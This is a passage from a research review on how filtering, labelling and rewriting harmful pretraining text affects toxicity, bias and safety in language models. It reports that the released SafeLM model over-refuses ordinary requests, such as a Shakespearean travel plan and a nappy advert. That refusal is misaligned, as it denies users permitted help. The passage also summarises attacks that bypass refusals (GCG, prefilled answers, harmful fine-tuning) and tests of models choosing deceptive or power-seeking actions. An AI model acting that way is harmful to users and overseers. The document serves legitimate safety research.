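| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
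| Quality, modelled on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

All five harm filters removed a larger share of mentions of Western women than of Western men, though with Perspective the difference was tiny. The quality filters removed a larger share of mentions of Western men. They also removed much more text, so they had a larger effect on women's share of mentions. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering, 21.2% after the C4 word list was applied, and 24.7% after the stricter quality filter.

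That does not make quality filters a fairer way of reducing harm, because the stricter one kept toxic text at a higher rate than other text. It kept 69% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, but only 55% of sentences overall. Some of the harm filters' effect on women may be intentional. The occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common occupations for that group in the unfiltered text. The experiment covers only people well known enough to have an entry, so it does not test pages that just say "my sister" or "a trans woman".

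### The 2026 audit

Stranisci and colleagues later audited four filters and three guardrails, and their audit included such general mentions. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned particular groups.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 99.3% |
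| HateBase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 29.0% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 6.5% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 26.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 37.9% | 98.7% |

The C4 word list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men, and mentions of Central Americans far more often than mentions of Western Europeans. The guardrails come from different organisations with different definitions of harm, so one company's policy cannot explain the pattern. The other three filters did not show this pattern. HateBase flagged transgender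 mentions less often, because its slurs mostly target other groups.

These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, according to the researchers, so they do not describe ordinary web text. In the earlier experiment, the same C4 word list removed at most 4.2% of any group's mentions. The figures also seem inconsistent. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for each group should add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%. Comparisons between groups are probably more reliable than the rates themselves, but they still depend on which sentences were included. For example, a large batch of sexual adverts naming Central American countries could produce rates close to 100%.

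Each guardrail also marked as unsafe between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged. More than two thirds of the sentences Llama Guard marked concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters is designed to detect.

The two students who would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences would also have kept 91.3% of those flagged by guardrails. One sentence flagged by the Dolma classifier explained how to examine a wart by scraping off some skin, and an annotator objected that deleting it would deprive patients of useful information. But two people cannot represent the public, and the 500 sentences they judged over-represented disputed cases. The students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but much of that agreement would have happened by chance because both usually chose to keep. Their agreement beyond chance was moderate,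 with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The task also asked them to weigh the drawbacks of deleting a text against those of keeping it, which may have made them more lenient than a plain question about toxicity.

### Would better classifiers solve the problem?

Welbl and colleagues suggest that less biased classifiers could ease the conflict between reducing toxicity and covering all groups. Existing classifiers differ widely, which leaves room for improvement. In the experiment on named people, profanity-check removed mentions of Western women at four times the rate for Western men, while Perspective removed both at nearly the same rate. On a collection of harmless queer slang, *SLAyiNG* (2025) reports false alarm rates of 31% for HateBERT and 8% for the Dolma classifier.

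Newer systems that take their definition of harm from a written policy should in principle handle context better. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed and use among themselves to express pride or friendship. Four moderation systems and four general language models had to tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. None reliably agreed with annotators from the communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black speakers. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The general models dated from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Filters can also miss harmful text because it is written in dialect. In *Not Safe for All* (2026), a test of filters for image generators, OpenAI's moderation service under-detected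 toxic prompts in non-standard dialects.

For some text, there may be no correct label to learn. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) collected the labels for those 300 posts from 21 members of the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. Agreement within each community was close to chance, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.06 and 0.21 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). The annotators had a good deal in common, since they all came from networks for AI researchers, so the wider communities seem even less likely to agree. The annotators' judgement also depended on whether a post's author belonged to the group, which a web page often does not reveal.

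Reclaimed slurs are an especially hard case, though. Better classifiers are still worth having, because they could avoid deleting articles about same-sex marriage or warts even if they misjudged every reclaimed slur. They would do little about the shortage of African American English, which comes mostly from the choice of sources. Language and quality filters make that shortage worse.

It is also unclear whether a model should write everything it can read. Welbl and colleagues think it unsafe for a model to use reclaimed slurs, because a model belongs to no community. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that write mainstream English. They also cite work in which language technology's poor understanding of these users' dialect kept them from using it. A base model learns to understand a dialect and to write it from the same pages, so document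 filters cannot separate the two abilities.

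## Does a model need to see toxic text to learn to avoid it?

A language model learns to recognise and to write insults from the same text, and Longpre and colleagues found that heavier toxicity filtering weakens both abilities. Li and colleagues argue that filtering can backfire once post-training begins, because a model trained on very little toxic language represents it poorly, and later training then cannot suppress it without damaging the model in other ways. When they added abusive forum posts to the training data of small models, those models were more toxic at first, but after preference training or steering they were less toxic than models trained only on clean text. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a much larger model. Filtering also works well against dangerous knowledge, so the argument does not apply to everything developers might want to remove.

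Li and colleagues start from earlier research in which post-training bypassed the mechanism behind toxic text but did not remove it. They reason that if developers cannot remove the mechanism, it may be better to give the model a clear concept of toxicity that post-training can act on.

### Why a rare concept is hard to suppress

A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, so the further the activations lie along the "toxicity" direction, the more strongly the model represents toxicity. A model represents more concepts than this space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

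Li and colleagues measure how much it affects a given concept with a quantity they call entanglement. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, written as a vector of length 1, its entanglement is

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. If the directions for toxicity and medicine overlap by 0.8, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units away from medicine. The model may then become politer but worse at discussing illness.

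To see whether rare concepts are more entangled, the researchers trained tiny models on artificial sequences. Three random processes each produced four distinct sequences, and the models had to fit these 12 features into four dimensions. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

or more, which is 0.43 here. The researchers varied how much data one of the processes contributed, and trained ten models on each mixture. When that process contributed little, its sequences were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other sequences, about 0.8. By analogy, a model trained on carefully cleaned web text might store toxicity on top of unrelated but more common concepts.

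### How steering works

Steering makes direct use of these directions. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, describe a common version, which starts from a set of texts $D^+$ that show a trait and a set $D^-$ that do not. If $h(x)$ stands for the model's activations at one layer after reading text $x$, the steering direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x).$$

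As the model generates text, the program replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ without changing the model's parameters. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

Li and colleagues used a related method that acts on attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. For each head, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish toxic from benign ToxiGen statements using only that head's activations. They then shifted the activations of the 30 heads with the most accurate probes away from toxicity, at one of three strengths.

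They also used the probes to check the theory in a real language model. The probes' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in a model trained with 4chan posts than in one trained without them. But more attention heads reached high accuracy, and steering uses those heads.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

For the main experiment, the researchers trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and added 4chan posts in steps of 5%, up to 25%, training each mixture twice. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and used Perspective to score the continuations of 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. The table compares the clean model with the one trained with 10% 4chan data. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and the loss is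 for ordinary web text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
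| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

In the study's strongest result, preference training lowered the ToxiGen score by 22 points for the model trained on 4chan data, but by only 2.5 points for the model trained without it. The two models ended up with almost the same loss, so the larger drop did not reduce general ability.

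Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, made much less difference. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Models trained on different text in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining looked alike after supervised fine-tuning, but those trained on safety-related text lost fewer of their refusals during later preference training. Some effects of pretraining data may therefore become visible only during preference training.

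The steering results look impressive, but strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one. It raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, an 84% rise in perplexity, compared with a 32% rise for the clean model. A fairer comparison uses settings that do similar damage, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (loss 2.85) and strong steering of the clean one (2.88). The 4chan model is then still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

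The same steering strength also did more damage to the 4chan model, which counts slightly against the theory. If that model's concept of toxicity was less entangled, steering should have had fewer side effects. Perhaps the same nominal strength has a larger effect on a model with a more distinct toxicity direction.

Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 harmful requests. The 4chan model carried out 38.5% of them and the clean model 46%, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be due to chance.

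### Would a larger model need extra toxic text?

Adding toxic data helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose beyond that. With preference training, the best share was between 10% and 15%. Li and colleagues do not recommend these shares to others and say developers should find the right amount by experiment.

Large models may need a much lower share of toxic text. In the 10% mixture, the model was trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan. A 10-trillion-token collection that is only 1% abusive contains 100 billion abusive tokens, fifty times as many. If learning a clear concept of toxicity depends on the number of examples rather than their share, a large model may learn one from ordinary web text, or even from text that an imperfect filter has cleaned.

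Larger models also have more room for concepts. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the minimum overlap given by the formula above is less than 0.016, however many concepts there are. Actual overlaps can be much larger than this minimum, as they were in the toy models, but crowding need not be nearly as severe in larger models.

The experiment also differs from the decision developers usually face, which is whether to keep or remove the few percent of web text that is toxic. Few would add 4chan until it made up a tenth of the data. The comparison between 0% and 5% 4chan is closer to the usual decision. After preference training, the ToxiGen score was 38.9 without 4chan and 33.9 with 5%. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 39.3 and 38.4.

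4chan is an extreme source, and its posts are also unusually short and conversational. The models trained on them had more training text in total, too. A control model trained on the same amount of polite forum discussion instead would show whether toxicity itself was responsible for the results.

The scoring is another weakness. Perspective often misses veiled hostility, so a model that had switched from open abuse to polite prejudice could score well. Having people rate the output could help detect this.

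The steering results may matter less in practice than the preference-training results. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark comparison in which steering vectors did poorly against simple prompting and fine-tuning. Bodin and colleagues note that a steering direction can work for some inputs and not others, and can have the opposite of the intended effect.

### Removing knowledge and changing conduct

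*Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence that leaving text out of training can make a model safer. The study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and removed text related to biological weapons from the data for some of them. The strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On multiple-choice questions about the removed subject, a model trained with a somewhat milder filter scored 34%, compared with 44% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing.

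The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the post-training safeguards.

However, the filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but had not changed how the models would use them if a prompt supplied them.

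The paper explains why its results differ from those on toxicity by distinguishing such facts from conduct. It counts both rudeness and attempts to comply with a harmful request as conduct, because neither requires precise knowledge.

To test the distinction, the researchers attacked two assistants with 1.7 billion parameters from a safety-pretraining study, one of which was trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered assistant was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful replies, and it complied substantially more often than the unfiltered one when the prompt contained a few examples of harmful compliance. These results fit the distinction, but the biology experiment used larger models and different training data, which could also explain why its results differed.

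*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions part of the evidence on knowledge. It altered some of the attention weights of the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model without changing the model's output. The altered model then responded more slowly to the attack than a filtered one, even though no information had been removed from it. Slow relearning can therefore partly reflect how a model's weights are arranged. This makes the durability result harder to interpret, but the filtered models still knew less to begin with.

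### Learning to refuse an unfamiliar subject

If a model must learn about something to avoid it, filtering that material out of the training data should make refusals harder to teach. Rathi and Radford found that whether it does depends on how the filter works. They removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their most effective filter replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never trained on it. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Deleting whole documents weakened predictions much less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the compute.

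The researchers then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, the model with token-level removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford do not think this contradicts Li and colleagues. Their model only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is easy when the whole vocabulary of a subject is missing from the training data. A model cannot recognize toxicity this way. Any model will have read each word in "Go back to where you came from" thousands of times, and the words are hostile only in context.

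A further test supports this explanation. The filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but they had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore have trouble getting such a model to discuss migraines but refuse questions about viruses. Telling a hateful remark from a news report that quotes it requires a similarly fine distinction.

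### Evidence for and against from other experiments

Several studies suggest that training on harmful text does make models worse. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that removing the toxic 3.4% of sentences from the training data made very small models less biased. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance equally but reduced bias less, so the improvement did not come only from having less data. However, the experiment did not include post-training, the stage where Li and colleagues expect toxic data to help.

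*DANGERLENS* (2026) compares half-billion-parameter models that were exposed to harmful material before safety training with models that were not. After safety training, both groups almost never complied with harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 25% for the exposed models and 19% for the others. Safety training had evidently hidden a difference between the groups that this fine-tuning brought back.

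*IF-GUIDE* (2025) limits what a model learns from toxic text during training. The method estimates how much individual tokens contribute to toxic output and suppresses their influence. In the best cases, toxicity was a third of what it was with standard post-training methods, including preference training. This shows that developers can reduce toxicity before post-training, but not that deleting toxic text would work as well, because the method leaves that text in the training data.

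*Alignment Pretraining* is the closest parallel to the 4chan experiment in a larger model, though it studied a different kind of harm. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. It then described situations to each model and counted how often the model chose the worse of two actions. The figures below are for models without added examples of good behaviour.

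| Text about misbehaving AI | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Amount found in ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Filtered out, with most other text about AI | 31% | 31% |
| Extra text throughout training | 51% | 27% |
| Extra text in roughly the last tenth only | 67% | 45% |
| Extra text in the last 1% only | 74% | 46% |

Adding extra text throughout training made the base model worse but the finished assistant better, as 4chan text did. Adding the same kind of text late made both worse, so the timing may matter as much as the amount. Each figure comes from a single training run, and most of the post-training safety examples dealt with other harms, so the reversal could be specific to this set-up.

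Examples of good behaviour had a larger effect than either filtering or extra bad examples. A model given the good examples throughout pretraining chose the worse action only 13% of the time after post-training. Many of these examples describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so the model still learned what the harmful option looked like.

The context in which a model sees toxic language also seems to matter. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned a base model with 7 billion parameters on 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from a Reddit debating forum. In some runs, the training prompts asked for a mean or harassing reply. Four of the five such prompts produced a model that was less abusive in later tests than one trained with a competing method. A likely explanation is that the model learned to be abusive when asked, and so became less likely to be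 abusive otherwise.

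## Is harmful text better rewritten or labelled than deleted?

Instead of deleting abusive text from training data, a developer can label it as toxic or have another model rewrite it to explain the harm. Both methods are meant to let a model learn from harmful text while making the model less likely to imitate it. In small models, they have mostly worked better than deletion, though rewriting has a weakness when the facts themselves are harmful.

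### Labels that a prompt can use later

Labelling changes the context in which a model predicts each token. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used the classifier Detoxify to score every sentence of the training data, and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each one. If $c$ is the marker before the current sentence, the model learns to lower

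$$-\log p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A model trained on labelled text still learns to predict insults, but mainly after the "bad" marker. Users of the finished model put the "good" marker at the start of the text.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used labels in plain English, which makes the idea easy to see:

- Training text: *This is a non-toxic post. Post:* The bus was late again, so we walked.
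- Later prompt: *This is a non-toxic post. Post:* My neighbour's dog

Toxic training samples began with "This is a toxic post" instead. After training on many samples of both kinds, the model predicts non-abusive text after the non-toxic label, so it continues the sentence about the dog without abuse.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. When the models generated text without a prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the model trained on labelled text. The model trained on filtered text was second best on toxicity, although the researchers repeated the remaining documents so that it trained on just as many tokens. The model trained on labelled text was slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, while the filtered model was worse.

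Labelling worked better when it began at the start of training. Models that trained normally for the first 50% or 90% of training, then with labels for the rest, produced more toxic text than the model trained with labels throughout. But even that model remained open to attack. When a program searched for prompts that would draw out abuse, the average toxicity of the model's replies kept rising over ten rounds, with no clear plateau.

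Prabhumoye and colleagues at Nvidia tested larger models. They cut documents into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. About 4% scored 0.5 or more, and 35% scored below 0.1. They labelled 90% of the samples in these two groups and left the rest of the data, about two thirds, unchanged. For comparison, they also trained models on data in which harmless samples replaced the toxic 4%.

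In models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, labels lowered the probability of toxicity by 61% on average and replacement lowered it by 17%. With 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 69.5% and 19.6%. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter achieved reductions of 53% on toxic prompts and 61% on non-toxic ones, but it deleted 78% of the documents. The two studies used different models and different versions of Perspective, so the comparison is rough.

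More detailed labels did not help. When Prabhumoye and colleagues gave a small model exact scores such as 0.67 instead of two fixed values, the reduction shrank from 36% to 7%.

Labelling training text does little to reduce toxic output unless the prompt includes the non-toxic label. Without it, the average reduction was 54 percentage points smaller. A toxic label also works, so anyone who controls the whole prompt can use it to request toxic text. A company that runs its own chatbot can add the non-toxic label where users can't see it, but a company that publishes a model's parameters can't control which label people use.

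The labels are also only as accurate as the classifier. If the classifier marks harmless writing about gay people as toxic, that writing stays in the training data, but the model may learn to avoid the subject whenever it is prompted for clean text. Each study also used the same classifier to label the training data and to score the output, which may make the results look better than they are.

### How Safety Pretraining works

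Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined filtering, rewriting and labelling in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Their procedure has five steps:

1. They had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained a small classifier on the ratings. This classifier and a language model with 7 billion parameters then scored the training data. Each document got the higher of the two scores, so that as little harmful text as possible would slip through.
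2. For documents that scored 1 to 3, another language model wrote new versions with added context, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons. One web page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were. The rewritten collection came to more than 100 billion tokens.
3. Documents that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative.
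4. The model turned these dialogues into articles of the kind found on educational websites, which the researchers call moral education.
5. In harmful text, the researchers inserted a special warning token at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length. Safe text never contained it.

The warning token also makes possible a method of choosing words called SafeBeam, a variant of beam search, in which a program extends several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. SafeBeam discards the half of the candidates most likely to produce the warning token next, then picks the most probable of the rest. For example, if four candidates have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, and their chances of producing a warning token next are 20%, 2%, 15% and 1%, the program drops the first and third and picks the second.

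Base models do not answer requests, so the researchers tested them with harmful requests rewritten as unfinished texts. The standard model completed 44% of these texts harmfully, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model. Both models then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, and the paper describes their attack success rates afterwards as near zero.

The difference reappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the assistants on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The standard model's attack success rate nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%, which implies that it had been about 10% before, so "near zero" is generous. The safety-pretrained model's rate rose only slightly. (The section on further training explains why harmless data can weaken refusals.)

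### What each part contributed

The researchers also added the parts one at a time and measured attack success after the mathematics training, so these figures show how well the safeguards survived that training rather than how safe the base models were.

| Training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 38.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
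| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tokens | about 8% |

The second row is the most surprising, because training on safe text alone made the model easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen harmful patterns cannot learn how to respond to them. The 4chan experiment and the *Deep Ignorance* attack on two models from this study provide similar evidence. Still, the increase is only five points and could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

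The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for refusal dialogues and 10.2 for rewriting. The order in which the parts were added also affects these figures, since a part added last has less left to improve. Every addition also brought in new synthetic text, so a fuller test would add the same amount of synthetic text on neutral subjects for comparison.

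Warning tokens worked much better when introduced in pretraining. When the researchers introduced them only in post-training, the attack success rate after mathematics training was about 30%.

None of these changes to the training data made much difference to general ability. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 42.8% with ordinary data, 42.7% with safe documents only, and 42.9% with the rewritten documents, refusals and moral education.

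### What rewriting leaves in the data

Rewriting keeps information, which is a drawback when the information is dangerous. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using a made-up world of drugs and their effects. In that world, asking which drug causes heart failure counts as harmful, but asking what a drug does is harmless, even if the answer is heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects.

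The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of the data and taught them to refuse harmful questions. They then tested one attack that wrote the first word of the answer for the models and another that fine-tuned them on harmless data.

| Treatment of the training data | First word supplied | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
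| Harmful answers rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Every mention of a harmful effect deleted | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| Harmful answers deleted, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Rewriting did worse than deletion because a warning about a drug still names the drug. Deletion did not work well either, since a model that has read "drug B leads to heart failure" can reverse the statement. Removing every mention of a harmful effect prevented this, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

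The distinction between facts and conduct in *Deep Ignorance* explains why these results do not contradict those of Maini and colleagues. In the artificial world, the harm is the model knowing a fact, while ordinary safety tests mostly measure conduct. The warnings in that world also came from a fixed template and were much cruder than the parent's explanation of the postcard. Even so, a developer who wanted to keep instructions for a biological weapon out of a model would do better to delete them than to rewrite them as a classroom lesson.

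Rewriting can also preserve prejudice. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, developed a method that changes the toxic parts of a text and keeps as much of the rest as possible. One language model rewrites the text. A second, small model, fine-tuned on hate speech, shows which words a hateful writer would favour, and the program makes those words less probable. It produces several versions $y$ of each original $a$ and keeps the one with the highest value of

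$$\lambda\,(1 - t(y)) + (1-\lambda)\,s(a,y),$$

where $t$ is the toxicity score from Detoxify, $s$ measures similarity in meaning and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on the rewritten text lowered its probability of toxicity from 0.42 to 0.18. This is promising, but Shao and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on a cleaned-up hate-speech collection rather than pretraining a new one. They also used Detoxify both to help choose the rewritten texts and to score the result. A rewrite that turns a slur into a polite claim that some group is inferior would score well on both parts of the formula.

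### Teaching a model to check its own text

As an alternative to rewriting, Li, Tang and colleagues added the verdicts shown in the last row of the table. They split each document into passages of up to 100 words and had a small guardrail model judge each one. After each passage they inserted either "Safe" or "Unsafe", with an unsafe verdict also giving the type of harm and including a token that ends the text. This trains the model to write a verdict at regular intervals and to stop if the verdict is unsafe. In Safety Pretraining, by contrast, a warning token can appear before the harmful words it refers to, and according to Li, Tang and colleagues, such tokens are much less effective without SafeBeam.

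The method was tested on models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of real web text. One attack gave the model the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. Another, GCG, searches for a string of odd characters that, when added to a request, makes a model comply. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Stage with verdicts | First 20 characters supplied | GCG |
|---|---|---|
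| None | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Post-training accounts for most of the improvement. Verdicts in pretraining alone did not help against these attacks, presumably because ordinary post-training did not train the model to keep writing them. But when post-training also included verdicts, having them in pretraining cut the remaining failures by more than half. The model trained on verdicts in both stages also recognised 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for the model trained on them only in post-training.

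The method held up well against fine-tuning only with help from the company running the model. The researchers assumed that the company would mix about 30 of its own examples into a customer's data and prompt the model to begin each answer with a verdict. With both measures, attack success was 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Without them, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%, which are the relevant figures for a model that anyone can download.

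The study also gives a reason for caution about the 44% and 11% in Safety Pretraining. On the same set of unfinished harmful texts, Li, Tang and colleagues' ordinary base model had an attack success rate of 9.9% without any safety verdicts. The two ordinary models differed in training data and amount of training, and the judging may have differed too. Still, a base model's result on this test seems to depend on a lot besides deliberate safety measures.

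### When to start

Safety Pretraining applied its changes from the first token. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, tested whether it would be better to wait. The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three models saw only safe text until the team introduced the rewritten text, refusals and other additions, after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. A fourth model, labelled 100%, never received them.

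With ordinary decoding, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe, which agrees with the earlier finding that safe text alone is not enough. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% gave the best result. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the warning token means. Against GCG attacks, however, SafeBeam worked better with models that started at 20% or 60%.

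Starting later also means that a model sees fewer refusals and less rewritten text, so the experiment changes the amount as well as the timing. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this material did not consistently make models safer, which suggests that timing itself matters. But the best starting point varies too much between tests for 20% to be a reliable rule for other developers.

Delay also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 12.7% for the model that started at once to 5.8% for the one that started at 60%. The model trained only on safe text scored 6.0%. Average scores over seven benchmarks differed much less, ranging from 35.6% to 37.2%.

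### Documents about well-behaved AI

Developers can also leave the harmful text as it is and add examples of good conduct. *Alignment Pretraining* added synthetic news articles, stories and research papers about AI systems that face a choice and act well. These made up about 1% of the training data and lowered the base model's rate of choosing the worse action from 45% to 9%.

The researchers had written documents to match the test scenarios, so the model might simply have learned the answers. But the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on 1,503 further questions for which they had written no documents.

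Timing mattered less here than in Sam and colleagues' study. One model received the good examples only in the last 1% of its training, and received about a tenth as many as the model given them throughout. After post-training, it chose the worse action only about two percentage points more often than the other model. A developer could therefore continue training an existing base model on such documents instead of training a new one. Adding the documents lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points.

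The scenarios do not test for toxic language, and picking one of two described actions is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave more widely.

### Do these models refuse too much?

A model that has read millions of refusals might start to refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues mention a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal in their introduction, but their evaluation reports none. On 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the safety-pretrained model was, if anything, more helpful than the standard one.

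Li, Tang and colleagues found over-refusal in SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues released. SafeLM refused to write a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, calling the style culturally inappropriate, and declined to help with a nappy advertisement because the product was for children. On 300 everyday requests, the judge rated 88.7% of its replies as helpful, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. On a test of following precise instructions, such as a ban on commas, SafeLM scored 13% and the ordinary model 27%.

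It is less clear that safety pretraining caused these refusals. The ordinary model in this comparison differed in both pretraining data and post-training, and the difference in post-training could explain much of the gap in following instructions. SafeLM's replies also beat those of a reference model 38% of the time, against 23% for the ordinary model's. Sam and colleagues, who gave all their models the same post-training, found that starting safety pretraining early slightly reduced refusals of everyday requests under ordinary decoding but slightly increased them with SafeBeam. Most likely, the released model does refuse too much, but much of the problem comes from its post-training or how the developer runs it.

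### Evidence from larger models

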